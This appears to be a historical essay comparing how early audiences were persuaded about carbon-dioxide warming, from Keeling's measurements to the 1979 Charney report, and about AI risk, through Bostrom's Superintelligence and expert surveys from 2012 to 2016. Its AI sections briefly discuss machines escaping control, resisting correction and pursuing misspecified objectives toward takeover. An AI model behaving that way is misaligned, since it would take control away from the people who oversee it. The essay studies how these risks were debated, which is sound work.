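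Utopia and catastrophe both require machines far more capable than those of 2009, and rapid progress would make both more likely. Unlike warming and cooling, they are not opposite ends of one scale. A person who rejects both is predicting that such machines will not arrive soon, which is not a halfway position and needs evidence like any other forecast.

The panel's research proposals were better than its message to the public. It wanted better checks on complex systems, smoother ways to pass control between machines and people, and machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. Anyone worried about Wiener's bottle factory could have supported all of these proposals.

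The panel's members were even willing to prepare for a harm that nobody had seen. They worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that learned about its victims over a long period and then acted in secret. The chairs knew of no such case, but the panel favoured research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Its members found criminals with better tools a more believable threat than machines that escaped control, which is understandable because criminals already existed.

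Press coverage complicated the attempt at reassurance. In July 2009, a month before the chairs published their interim report, the *New York Times* reported on the meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

Selman later recalled that the panel saw no great urgency, and that the warnings "came from outside AI, and were felt to be too alarmist". Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. He added that researchers had not predicted the success of neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights), and that many had moved away from them.

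AI researchers in 2009 knew far more than Bostrom did about what programs could do, and it was reasonable to trust them on that, but their knowledge turned out to be a poor guide to how fast programs would improve. Whether a very capable machine would resist correction was a question about goals and incentives, and experience building systems such as speech recognisers gave nobody special authority to answer it. Once an insider like Russell began to give the same warning, critics could no longer say that it came only from outsiders.

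### Scepticism as a political tool

Some critics continued to judge the speaker. In a 2016 article on superintelligence, Oren Etzioni, who had served on the AAAI panel, quoted an unnamed researcher who called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and compared him to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised in a postscript for the personal attack. The researcher did have a point about Bostrom's professional interest, since the institute Bostrom ran studied threats to humanity and would have had less work without them.

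Seth Baum, who directs another institute of that kind, asked in 2018 what interests the sceptics might have. He defined politicised scepticism as doubt expressed in public to achieve something other than a better understanding of the subject. In the 1950s, tobacco companies encouraged the idea that the link between smoking and cancer was unsettled, and fossil fuel interests later followed their example on global warming. Baum thought the same might happen with AI, because the large companies developing it would want to avoid regulation.

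He also described a motive that fits the academics better. Lighthill's report had led to deep cuts in British AI funding, and researchers who remembered such setbacks had reason to play down both hopeful and fearful talk of superintelligence.

Most of what Baum warned about had not happened yet, and he found only hints of it. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, who both had businesses to protect, had publicly dismissed fears about advanced AI. But nobody was running advertising campaigns, most of the debate was civil, and a survey of 45 projects that aimed at general AI had found only two that dismissed concerns about its risks.

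Baum's test has the same limits as the charge of alarmism. It gives readers a reason to rely less on Zuckerberg's word, but it doesn't show whether the arguments about AI are right, and Baum took no side on them. It is also hard to apply, because motives are difficult to establish. Baum suspected Steven Pinker of fitting his view of superintelligence to a larger story about human progress, but admitted he knew of no documentation of Pinker's motives.

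## What persuaded early audiences about carbon dioxide

By 1979 most of the climate scientists who had studied carbon dioxide closely expected it to warm the planet, though nobody had yet seen it do any harm and the world was barely warmer than in 1940. The scientists relied on a record of how much of the gas was in the air and on calculations of the heat it traps. Politicians and journalists paid more attention to droughts, which a few scientists blamed on a cooling planet.

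### Keeling's curve

In the mid-1950s a Scandinavian group set up fifteen stations to measure carbon dioxide in the air. The readings varied from day to day, and stations differed by as much as a factor of two. One leading authority thought getting reliable estimates from measurements in so limited an area was "almost hopeless". According to the American Institute of Physics history, much of the variation came from the group's own methods for analysing the air.

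Keeling thought he could find the sources of error and remove them. He used an infrared gas analyser, which shines infrared radiation through an air sample and compares the absorption with that of a reference gas of known composition. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, which is also why it warms the planet. The method was about ten times as precise as earlier ones, but it was expensive, and most scientists saw no point in such precision when carbon dioxide levels seemed to vary so much.

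Revelle and Suess had enough money to hire Keeling. Revelle wanted only a single set of measurements of average carbon dioxide concentrations around the world, which somebody could repeat in twenty years to see whether the concentrations had risen. Keeling instead took long series of readings in Antarctica and 3,400 metres up the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, far from factories and forests. He discarded readings taken when the wind brought gas from the volcano's own vents. By 1960, with just two full years of Antarctic data, he could report that concentrations were rising about as fast as one would expect if the sea was not absorbing most of the carbon dioxide from industry.

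Scientists accepted the carbon dioxide record quickly but argued about temperature for another two decades. One reason is that carbon dioxide mixes well. Radioactive carbon from bomb tests had shown that a gas released anywhere spreads from pole to pole within a few years, so two stations with clean air could represent the whole atmosphere. Temperature differs from place to place, so J. Murray Mitchell of the US Weather Bureau had to combine records from nearly 200 weather stations when he reported in 1963 that the world had been cooling since the 1940s. Even those stations covered the globe unevenly, and in 1976 two other researchers found that thermometers in the southern hemisphere had recorded warming.

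The rise in carbon dioxide was also large compared with the noise. The concentration at Mauna Loa swings by about 6 parts per million (ppm) every year, because northern plants take up the gas in spring and summer and release it in autumn and winter. Subtracting this regular cycle left a rise of a little under 1 ppm a year, and Keeling could detect differences of a few tenths of a ppm. A warming of a hundredth of a degree a year is harder to detect, because temperature also varies irregularly by a tenth of a degree or more from one year to the next.

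Finally, scientists could identify where the gas came from. Coal and oil are so old that they have lost all their radioactive carbon-14. In 1955 Suess found that newer wood contained proportionally less carbon-14 than older wood, as expected if the trees had taken in carbon from fossil fuels. Fuel statistics showed that people released about 78 billion tons of carbon by burning fossil fuels between 1958 and 1979. The atmosphere gained about 42 billion tons over the same period.

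Nobody could fully account for the rest of the carbon. Estimates of how much people had released by clearing forests since the early nineteenth century ran from 40 billion tons to more than 200 billion. Specialists argued at length in the 1970s about where the "missing" carbon had gone, but every side of that argument was compatible with Keeling's curve.

The Keeling curve persuaded Revelle's White House group, which wrote in 1965 that the data showed "clearly and conclusively" that fossil fuels were raising the concentration of carbon dioxide. Review panels and science journalists began using the curve soon afterwards. It was less persuasive to people who doubted that the gas mattered. In 1970 Helmut Landsberg wrote that, at the current rate of increase, carbon dioxide might at worst warm the world by 2 °C over 400 years, which could "hardly be called cataclysmic". That rate, about 1 ppm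 a year, would slightly more than double the concentration in 400 years, so Landsberg was assuming roughly 2 °C of warming per doubling, not far from what the worried scientists expected. He was calm about the warming because, like earlier forecasters, he left out exponential growth. If fuel use had kept growing by 4 per cent a year, as it had until the early 1970s, the concentration would have doubled by about 2030.

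### Plass, Kaplan and Möller

Keeling's readings could not show how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause, so scientists had to calculate it. For about ten years, the published calculations disagreed badly.

Physicists had better data after the Second World War, largely because weapons engineers needed to know how infrared radiation passes through air. Older experiments had shown smeared absorption bands, but at the low pressures of the upper atmosphere these turned out to be clusters of narrow lines with gaps between them. The lines of carbon dioxide and water vapour mostly fell at different wavelengths. In 1952 the physicist Lewis Kaplan used the new data to show that more carbon dioxide in the upper air must change the balance of radiation. Plass then used a computer to work through the infrared spectrum point by point and the atmosphere layer by layer, and by 1956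 he had calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would raise the temperature by 3.6 °C.

In 1960 Kaplan objected that Plass had greatly overestimated the effect of carbon dioxide by not allowing enough for clouds and water vapour, which already block a good part of the radiation that extra carbon dioxide would absorb. Kaplan accepted that the effect existed, and had helped to establish it. Plass defended his figure in print the following year. They disagreed about the size of the warming, but an outsider could easily have thought they disagreed about whether there would be any.

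In 1963 Fritz Möller, a meteorologist in Munich, calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by 1.5 °C if the amount of water vapour in the air stayed the same, but by about 10 °C if the vapour increased as the air warmed. He also found that a 1 per cent increase in cloudiness could cancel the effect of 10 per cent more carbon dioxide. John Mitchell's *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science* quotes Möller's conclusion that the carbon dioxide theory of climatic change "becomes very questionable". Revelle's group drew its wide range of possible warming for the year 2000 from Möller's work.

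The trouble came from calculating the balance of energy at the ground. Suppose extra carbon dioxide sends F more watts down to each square metre of the surface. For each degree that the surface warms, it radiates *a* more watts upward, and the warmer, moister air above it sends *b* more watts back down. The surface then has to warm by

ΔT = F / (a − b).

If F is 2 watts and *a* is 5.4, which are realistic but only illustrative values, the warming is about 1.5 °C when *b* is 4.1 and 10 °C when *b* is 5.2. Overestimating the second value of *b* by 2 per cent doubles the warming to about 20 °C. Nobody in 1963 could calculate *b* that accurately, and if it came out larger than *a*, the formula gave a meaningless result.

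Plass and Möller, like Callendar before them, had left out the heat that moving air carries away from the ground. Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022) explain in *Manabe’s Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* why this omission matters so much. When the ground becomes even slightly warmer than the air just above it, turbulence and evaporation carry the extra heat upward efficiently, so the ground and the lower atmosphere warm or cool roughly together. How much they warm depends on the energy entering and leaving at the top of the atmosphere, where the difference between the two is less sensitive to small errors than it is at the ground.

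### Manabe and Wetherald's solution

Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, who worked at an American government laboratory, published a calculation in 1967 that balanced the energy at the top. They represented the whole atmosphere by a single column of air, divided into layers, and their computer repeated these steps:

1. Calculate the radiation that carbon dioxide, water vapour and ozone absorb and emit in each layer, and adjust the layer's temperature.
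2. Wherever the temperature falls by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, move heat upward until it no longer does. This stands in for rising air.
3. Reset the water vapour in each layer so that its relative humidity stays the same.
4. Stop when as much energy leaves the top of the column as enters it.

Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold. Warmer air can hold more, so if relative humidity stays fixed, the amount of vapour rises with temperature. Manabe and Wetherald could not prove that it would stay fixed in a warmer world, but they pointed out that it hardly changes between summer and winter, even though temperature and winds change a lot. Arrhenius had made the same assumption in 1896. Jeevanjee and colleagues find that earlier researchers had each used one or two of the necessary ingredients, but that nobody before 1967 had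 combined rising air, fixed relative humidity and detailed radiation data in one model.

| Calculation | Heat carried by rising air | Warming from a doubling, fixed amount of vapour | Warming from a doubling, fixed relative humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plass, 1956 | Left out | 3.6 °C | Not calculated |
| Möller, 1963 | Left out | 1.5 °C | About 10 °C |
| Manabe and Wetherald, 1967 | Included | A little over 1 °C | About 2.3 °C |

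In Manabe and Wetherald's model, water vapour roughly doubled the warming, whereas in Möller's calculation it had multiplied the warming by six or seven. The model also cooled by about 2.3 °C when they halved the carbon dioxide. Wetherald notes in *Greenhouse Warming Research* that this symmetry between halving and doubling suggested the rule of equal warming for each doubling. When carbon dioxide increased, the stratosphere, the layer above about 10 to 15 kilometres, cooled while the air below it warmed. A brighter Sun would warm both, so later researchers could use this pattern to distinguish warming caused by carbon dioxide from warming caused by the Sun.

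The figure of 2.3 °C was more accurate than the method justified. Manabe and Wetherald left out the melting of snow and any change in clouds, and Jeevanjee and colleagues point out that errors in the radiation data happened to offset these omissions. The important achievement was that small changes in the assumptions about water vapour no longer produced large changes in the answer. Möller's point about clouds still stood, because the 1967 model held clouds fixed.

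The paper persuaded people who could follow the physics. Broecker later recalled that it had convinced him the problem was worth worrying about. Wetherald thought this theoretical work, together with Keeling's observations, had begun to move the greenhouse theory "from science fiction to science". He was not a neutral judge, but he was right in that readers could now check the theory line by line.

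In 1975 Manabe and Wetherald published *Effects of Doubling the CO2 Concentration on the Climate*, which used a three-dimensional climate model with winds, rain and snow. Doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the model's surface by about 3 °C, and by more at high latitudes, where melting snow uncovered darker ground that absorbed more sunlight. They warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously, and offered the results only as some indication of how carbon dioxide might affect temperatures in different places. The model covered a third of one hemisphere, with no seasons and clouds that never changed. Half of that area was land, and the other half was a shallow "swamp" that could supply moisture but could not store heat or carry it in currents.

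### Why nobody could yet see the warming

The theory predicted the warming from the rise in carbon dioxide that Keeling had measured with the formula ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀), where S is the climate sensitivity (the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) and C₀ and C are the initial and final concentrations. Between 1958 and 1979 the concentration rose from about 315 to 337 ppm, a ratio of 1.07, which has a base-2 logarithm of 0.097. With a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, the eventual warming is 0.097 × 3, or about 0.3 °C. A sensitivity of 1.5 °C gives 0.15 °C, and one of 4.5 °C gives 0.44 °C.

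That is the warming after the oceans have caught up. If about half of it had appeared by 1979, thermometers should have shown an extra 0.15 °C over 21 years. Natural changes were at least as large. The warming between 1885 and 1940, which was mostly natural, averaged roughly 0.2 °C every 21 years. Northern latitudes then cooled by about half a degree between 1940 and 1970. Haze from the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali also cooled the world measurably for a year or two.

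Warming from carbon dioxide still could not be detected in 1979. The National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science* describes temperature records going back to the 1880s as showing no definitive trend. The lack of a trend weakened the theory no more than the cooling after 1940 had, because the predicted warming was too small to stand out.

Carbon dioxide was expected to increase by 25 per cent by 2000, enough to eventually cause about twice the warming that occurred from 1885 to 1940, so the warming would be easier to see by then. In *Nature* in 1972, Sawyer, of the UK Meteorological Office, predicted 0.6 °C of warming by the end of the century. He saw "no immediate cause for alarm", but thought the matter certainly needed more study.

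### Simulations and historical records

Whether climatologists were persuaded by a calculation like Manabe and Wetherald's depended a good deal on what they were used to treating as evidence. Many had spent their careers compiling statistics. In *The Discovery of Global Warming*, Weart explains that theories of climate had long consisted of a page or two of plausible argument and perhaps a few equations. Their inventors could show that a proposed cause was about the right size but could not rule out a better explanation, so meteorologists used "theorist" almost as an insult.

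Hubert Lamb was the leading figure among those who trusted records. He reconstructed past climates from old documents, and in 1972 he became the first director of the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. He had found many large climate shifts since medieval times, long before people burned much coal, and the carbon dioxide theory explained none of them. He called the effects of the gas "doubtful". J. Murray Mitchell, who worked with both records and calculations, was less skeptical. Mitchell (1976) wrote that scientists had proposed a bewildering variety of theories of climatic change and could not yet confidently tell which were valid. He expected many of them to be valid, since no single process was likely to explain everything.

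Modellers replied, in effect, that the records included no world with twice as much carbon dioxide, so they could study one only by calculation. A researcher could also change one thing in a model and leave everything else alone, which is impossible in the real atmosphere. The National Research Council's *Energy and Climate* (1977) called modelling "the most clearly promising path", but acknowledged that the models were still too simple for subtle questions.

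Lamb's climate shifts showed that carbon dioxide was not the only cause of climatic change, and that forecasts that left out the other causes could be wrong for decades. They did not show that the gas had little effect, since carbon dioxide could affect the climate without having caused a cold century in the Middle Ages, just as smoking can cause heart disease without causing every death from it. The shifts may even have been a reason for more concern. If modest natural causes could move the climate that far, it was not very stable, which contradicted the belief some people still held in the balance of nature.

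A model adjusted to reproduce today's climate may still respond incorrectly to more carbon dioxide, and several models may agree because they share a mistake. Lamb and his colleagues therefore had good reason to want a check independent of the models, but the one they preferred, the temperature record, would not be ready for another twenty years.

### The droughts and the cooling scare

Bad weather did great damage between 1972 and 1974. Drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, contributed to a famine that killed perhaps 100,000 people. The Soviet harvest failed in 1972, and the government bought so much American grain that prices rose worldwide. The monsoon failed in India. The winters of 1972 and 1973 were unusually severe in Asia and parts of North America, and the first satellite records showed snow and ice spreading across the northern hemisphere.

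In 1968 Reid Bryson showed a symposium in Dallas a graph on which dust in the Caucasus rose along with Soviet economic output. He blamed such dust, along with smoke, for the cooling since the 1940s. The cooling was strongest in the north, and he thought it was pushing the monsoon rains towards the equator, away from the Sahel and northern India.

Mitchell was on the same panel in Dallas and disagreed. His calculations suggested that people had not put enough particles into the air to explain the cooling, though he thought the effect of particles might eventually outweigh that of carbon dioxide. In 1971 S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that four times as much dust and haze might be enough to start an ice age. Critics soon found that the two had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the greenhouse warming, and Schneider himself helped correct the work.

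Bryson's warning reached governments quickly. In April 1974 the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, told the United Nations General Assembly that changes in climate might be threatening the monsoon belt, and proposed an urgent international investigation. That August the Central Intelligence Agency finished a study of climate and food supplies that relied heavily on work by Bryson's group at the University of Wisconsin. A presidential message had mentioned carbon dioxide nine years earlier, but it had caused far less concern.

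The difference was that people could see the damage from the droughts, but nobody had traced the droughts to dust, the cause Bryson named, so the damage did not count as observed harm from dust. One dry decade could have come from dust, natural changes in the oceans or chance. Researchers have since attributed the Sahel drought mainly to changes in sea-surface temperature, with sulphate pollution from northern industry as a probable contributor. Bryson may therefore have been partly right about the drought, though he was wrong about the direction of global temperature.

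The public was mostly confused because, as Weart writes, experts disagreed over whether pollution would bring warming or an appalling new ice age. In 1975 the *New York Times* reported that major cooling might lie ahead, and later that two articles countered the view that a cold period was due. *Newsweek* published "The Cooling World" the same year. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) note in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* that none of the four scientists named in the *Newsweek* article offered a forecast. Three described the recent cooling and one discussed climate and farming. Reporters need a recent event to base a story on, and cold weather was easy to find.

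Peterson and colleagues also searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, *Nature* and JSTOR for work from 1965 to 1979 relevant to climate over the following decades to a century, and followed up the references. Of the 71 papers and reports they found, 7 pointed to cooling, 44 to warming and 20 to neither. The neutral group included papers that discussed both warming and cooling influences without choosing between them, or that called the evidence insufficient. The cooling papers received 325 citations up to 1983 and the warming papers 2,043. Manabe and Wetherald's 1967 paper alone received 306, nearly as many as all the cooling papers together.

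Their list gives publication dates, so it is possible to see when the balance changed.

| Published | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 to 1974 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 1975 to 1979 | 2 | 10 | 31 |

Cooling was a minority view in both periods, so a journalist who reported in 1974 that experts expected an ice age was far from correct. But fewer than half of the papers up to the end of the droughts pointed to warming, so a report that year that experts were divided was close to correct.

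The count treats a paper that estimated the effect of doubled carbon dioxide as a warming paper even if it made no forecast, and it may treat a paper on dust as a cooling one in the same way. Peterson and colleagues also admit that an electronic search would not reproduce their list exactly, because they added works from reference lists and histories. A few wrong classifications would not reverse a margin of 44 to 7. The 24 leading climatologists who answered a 1977 survey, conducted after a severe winter in the eastern United States, also tended to expect slight warming.

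By then other researchers had largely settled the argument about dust. James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA put the haze from Mount Agung into a climate model, which reproduced the size and timing of the cooling that followed the eruption. In 1978 they concluded that greenhouse warming had become the stronger influence. Unlike the droughts, the eruption provided a small experiment with a known cause and a measured result.

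### The Charney report

In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how reliable the forecasts of warming were. The Academy deliberately looked outside the board that normally dealt with climate and assembled nine scientists under Jule Charney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a pioneer of computer weather forecasting. They met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July. Manabe and Hansen supplied results but were not members. The group also consulted Richard Lindzen of Harvard, who later became one of the best-known critics of warnings about warming.

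In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues asked how well anyone could project the climate if they knew how much the concentration of carbon dioxide would rise and when. They did not try to predict how much fuel people would burn or what warming would do to society, and so left out most of what made the subject contentious.

Charney and colleagues began with the heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide would trap, about 4 watts per square metre. They trusted this figure to within 25 per cent because several methods agreed and laboratory measurements supported them. They were also willing to criticise scientists who were worried about carbon dioxide. JASON, a group of scientists that advised the US government, had used 6 to 8 watts in an interim report, and Charney and colleagues wrote that this was up to twice the correct value.

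Next they divided the 4 watts by the extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming. Feedbacks that amplify the warming reduce this loss.

| Effects included | Additional heat lost per degree (watts per square metre) | Warming from a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature only | 4 | 1 °C |
| Plus more water vapour | 2 | 2 °C |
| Plus less snow and ice | 1.7 | 2.4 °C |

The uncertainty in the last row allowed anything from 1.6 to 4.5 °C.

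The group then spent much of its effort looking for a mistake, checking whether anything could cancel most of the warming. Clouds were the most serious candidate, because low clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and a warmer world might have more of them. Charney and colleagues estimated that a 1 per cent increase in clouds at every level would offset about 0.4 of the 4 watts, so clouds would have to increase by about 10 per cent to cancel the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. The members found no evidence of such a strong response, but they described clouds as one of the weakest parts of the models and said that observations were not good enough to check them.

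The group also considered the deep ocean. Most modellers had assumed that only about the top 70 metres of the sea needed to warm before temperatures settled, which would take about a decade. The group thought that water down to several hundred metres might also absorb heat, which would delay the warming by several decades but not prevent it. With such a delay, temperature measurements might give no clear warning until a considerable change in climate was already unavoidable.

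The 1979 report "Carbon Dioxide and Climate" stated that the panel had tried and been "unable to find" any overlooked effect that could make the warming negligible or reverse it. The panel's members could all have missed the same effect. Still, their search was much better evidence than another forecast, because they had examined the objections one by one and published their reasons for rejecting them. Callendar's critics had never given such a careful defense of their idea that the sea would absorb all the added carbon dioxide.

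The group based its final range on five results from three-dimensional models, three from Manabe's laboratory and two from Hansen's. Only one had been published. The results ranged from about 2 to 3.9 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The group judged that Manabe's models made some feedbacks too weak and Hansen's made them too strong, so it took 2 °C from Manabe's models as a lower bound and 3.5 °C from the more realistic of Hansen's two as an upper bound. It then lowered the bottom by 0.5 °C and raised the top by 1 °C to allow for remaining doubts, mostly about clouds, which gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with 3 °C as the most probable value.

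The members rightly called their bounds "at best informed guesses", because the five results came from only two laboratories, so they were not five independent tests, and no formula produced the extra margins. Support for the range came from the simple calculation, which had given almost the same range and whose steps could be understood without a large computer. The members had much less confidence in forecasts for particular regions, which the models could not yet simulate accurately.

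Scientists received the 1979 Charney report well. *Science* covered it that November under the headline "CO2 in Climate: Gloomsday Predictions Have No Fault". The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982), a second assessment by a different panel, kept the same range of projected warming. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that commissioned Charney's group, had written in the 1979 report's foreword that its conclusions might be "comforting to scientists but disturbing to policymakers".

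Policymakers showed little sign of being disturbed. Eight days before Charney's group met, President Carter had announced a large programme to make synthetic fuel from coal and shale, which releases more carbon dioxide than burning ordinary oil. Congress set up a corporation to pay for the programme in the Energy Security Act of June 1980. The Act also asked the Academy for a further study of carbon dioxide. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983), reprinted excerpts from Charney's report.

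## What persuaded early audiences about AI risk

Charney's group could check the carbon dioxide warning against quantities that other scientists had measured, but nobody could do that for advanced AI when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. People who took AI risk seriously before 2022 had an argument, some expert opinion, a few small experiments and, increasingly, machines that worked better than expected. Each convinced somewhat different people.

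### Bostrom's argument and the demand for data

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was best received outside AI research. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in January 2015 he gave $10 million for research grants through the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded. Some academics also engaged with the book, including Brundage (2015), who reviewed it for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*.

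AI researchers were much less receptive. *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016) describes their reactions to Bostrom's talk at that year's AAAI conference in Phoenix. Some complained on social media that the invitation gave him credibility he did not deserve. On a panel afterwards, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, got supportive laughs when he pointed out that the talk contained no data, though he quickly acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. Thomas Dietterich, AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if people had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by thinking only of how to abuse it.

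Critics often dismissed Bostrom's book as philosophy. Conitzer, who works on AI at Duke University and held a Musk-funded grant, thought the field's habits explained much of this. A typical AI course, including his own, spends a little time on philosophical puzzles and then moves on to writing programs that play games like Connect Four. Researchers win respect by finding a better algorithm for an established problem, and after two collapses in funding they avoided anything that looked like hype. These habits help explain why few of them had practice judging an argument like Bostrom's, but they are not objections to it.

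The complaint about data was fairer, but part of the argument doesn't need data. Suppose a machine has to divide 100 units of money among ten things that people value equally, but its objective counts only nine of them. Any unit it gives the tenth could raise its score elsewhere, so the best-scoring plan gives the tenth nothing. A less capable machine that stops halfway to that plan might still leave the tenth five units. Anyone can check this on paper, but it takes observation to find out how often real objectives omit something important, whether the omitted thing competes with the rest, and whether designers would notice in time.

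An argument without data could show that a capable machine can be dangerous even if nobody gave it a harmful goal, but it could not establish the probability of catastrophe. Dietterich's question also had no good answer in 2016, because no machine could yet design a better machine. Arrhenius relied on theory too in 1896, but he had measurements to put into his equations.

### Lists of experts

People who could not judge the argument asked what experts thought of it, but they disagreed about who the experts were. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, says that around 2007 most people wanted to hear the warning from somebody other than "random Internet crackpots", and that after Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had spoken up, people wanted to hear it from those who built AI.

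Naam, in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, had just quoted four prominent researchers who were not worried: Etzioni, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Michael Littman of Brown University. Slate Star Codex responded with a list of twelve researchers, including Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training programs by reward). The list was weaker evidence of danger than it looked, because researchers could qualify by expecting vastly superhuman machines soon, whether or not they feared them. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, welcomed such machines as humanity's heirs. Two of the twelve, Alan Turing and I. J. Good, had already died. The field had thousands of members, so either side could have compiled a long list.

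### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Few people remembered the poll forty years later, when Müller and Bostrom came across it while preparing their own survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

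They sent out their questions in 2012 and 2013 and published a short account in 2014. They asked when a machine would exist that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents then had to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Median year for an even chance of such a machine | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
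|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom added together the probabilities of the two bad outcomes and wrote that experts put the chance of a bad result at 31 per cent. But two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences the pair had organised or hosted, and one of these groups of attendees was committed to building general AI. The other 55 respondents put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 7 per cent on average. That is still a remarkable estimate for people to give about their own work, and it would have been the better figure to publicise.

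The invitation also said that Bostrom would use the results in his book, which may have put some people off. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who had not replied and got three more responses. These did not suggest that non-respondents expected such machines later than respondents did, but three responses were too few to settle the question.

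The results spread quickly, but not always accurately. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) opened with the replies of the most-cited authors. The headline of Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015) seems to have misreported the average estimate of 18 per cent as a share of experts. If every respondent had put the chance at 18 per cent, the average would have been the same, but none of them would have thought catastrophe likely.

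### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni objected to Bostrom's reliance on surveys and responded with one of his own. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, describes it in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016 AAAI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, senior researchers honoured for their work. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 80 who replied (41 per cent), none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years and 25 per cent never.

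Etzioni added the last two groups together and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5 per cent considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The headline said that experts did not think it was a threat to humanity. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, cited the 92 per cent figure as a sign that experts were sceptical of Bostrom.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked his respondents about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll himself and ticked "more than 25 years". Müller and Bostrom had asked about a threat, and more than half of the 29 most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance to the two bad outcomes combined. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's reasoning people should also ignore the catastrophic risks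 of climate change.

A danger can be real even if it is decades away. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey thought a machine able to do most jobs was as likely as not by 2050, and gave it a 50 per cent chance of leading to superintelligence within another 30 years. Someone with exactly those views would have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. The one result that helped Etzioni's case was that a quarter of the fellows he polled answered "never".

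In his response that November, Etzioni said both sides agreed that scientists should assess the risk of AI "based on data". But the data in this exchange were opinions about when advanced AI would arrive. Bostrom had written that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he thought the survey respondents gave too little weight to later dates.

### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

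*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the best survey of the period. In May and June 2016 the team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, which reduced the risk that people with strong views on it would be more likely to reply. The team also compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in seniority, citations and origin.

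Some survey respondents read a passage from Russell about both the difficulty of stating an AI system's objectives and the system's incentive to keep control. They were then asked, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?"

| Is it an important problem? | | How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other AI problems? | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |
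| Important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Not important | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |

Seventy per cent therefore called the problem at least moderately important, and 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reported the first result as part of "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. A sceptic could have quoted the second just as accurately. Many respondents evidently held both views. J. S. Sawyer took a similar position on carbon dioxide in 1972, when he saw no immediate cause for alarm but wanted more study. A researcher who accepted only what Russell's passage said about objectives could also have called the problem important.

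The median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. AI Impacts considered this figure notable but said it might reflect people's trouble with small probabilities. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly correct. Even so, 48 per cent wanted society to prioritise research on reducing AI's risks more, and only about one in ten wanted society to prioritise it less.

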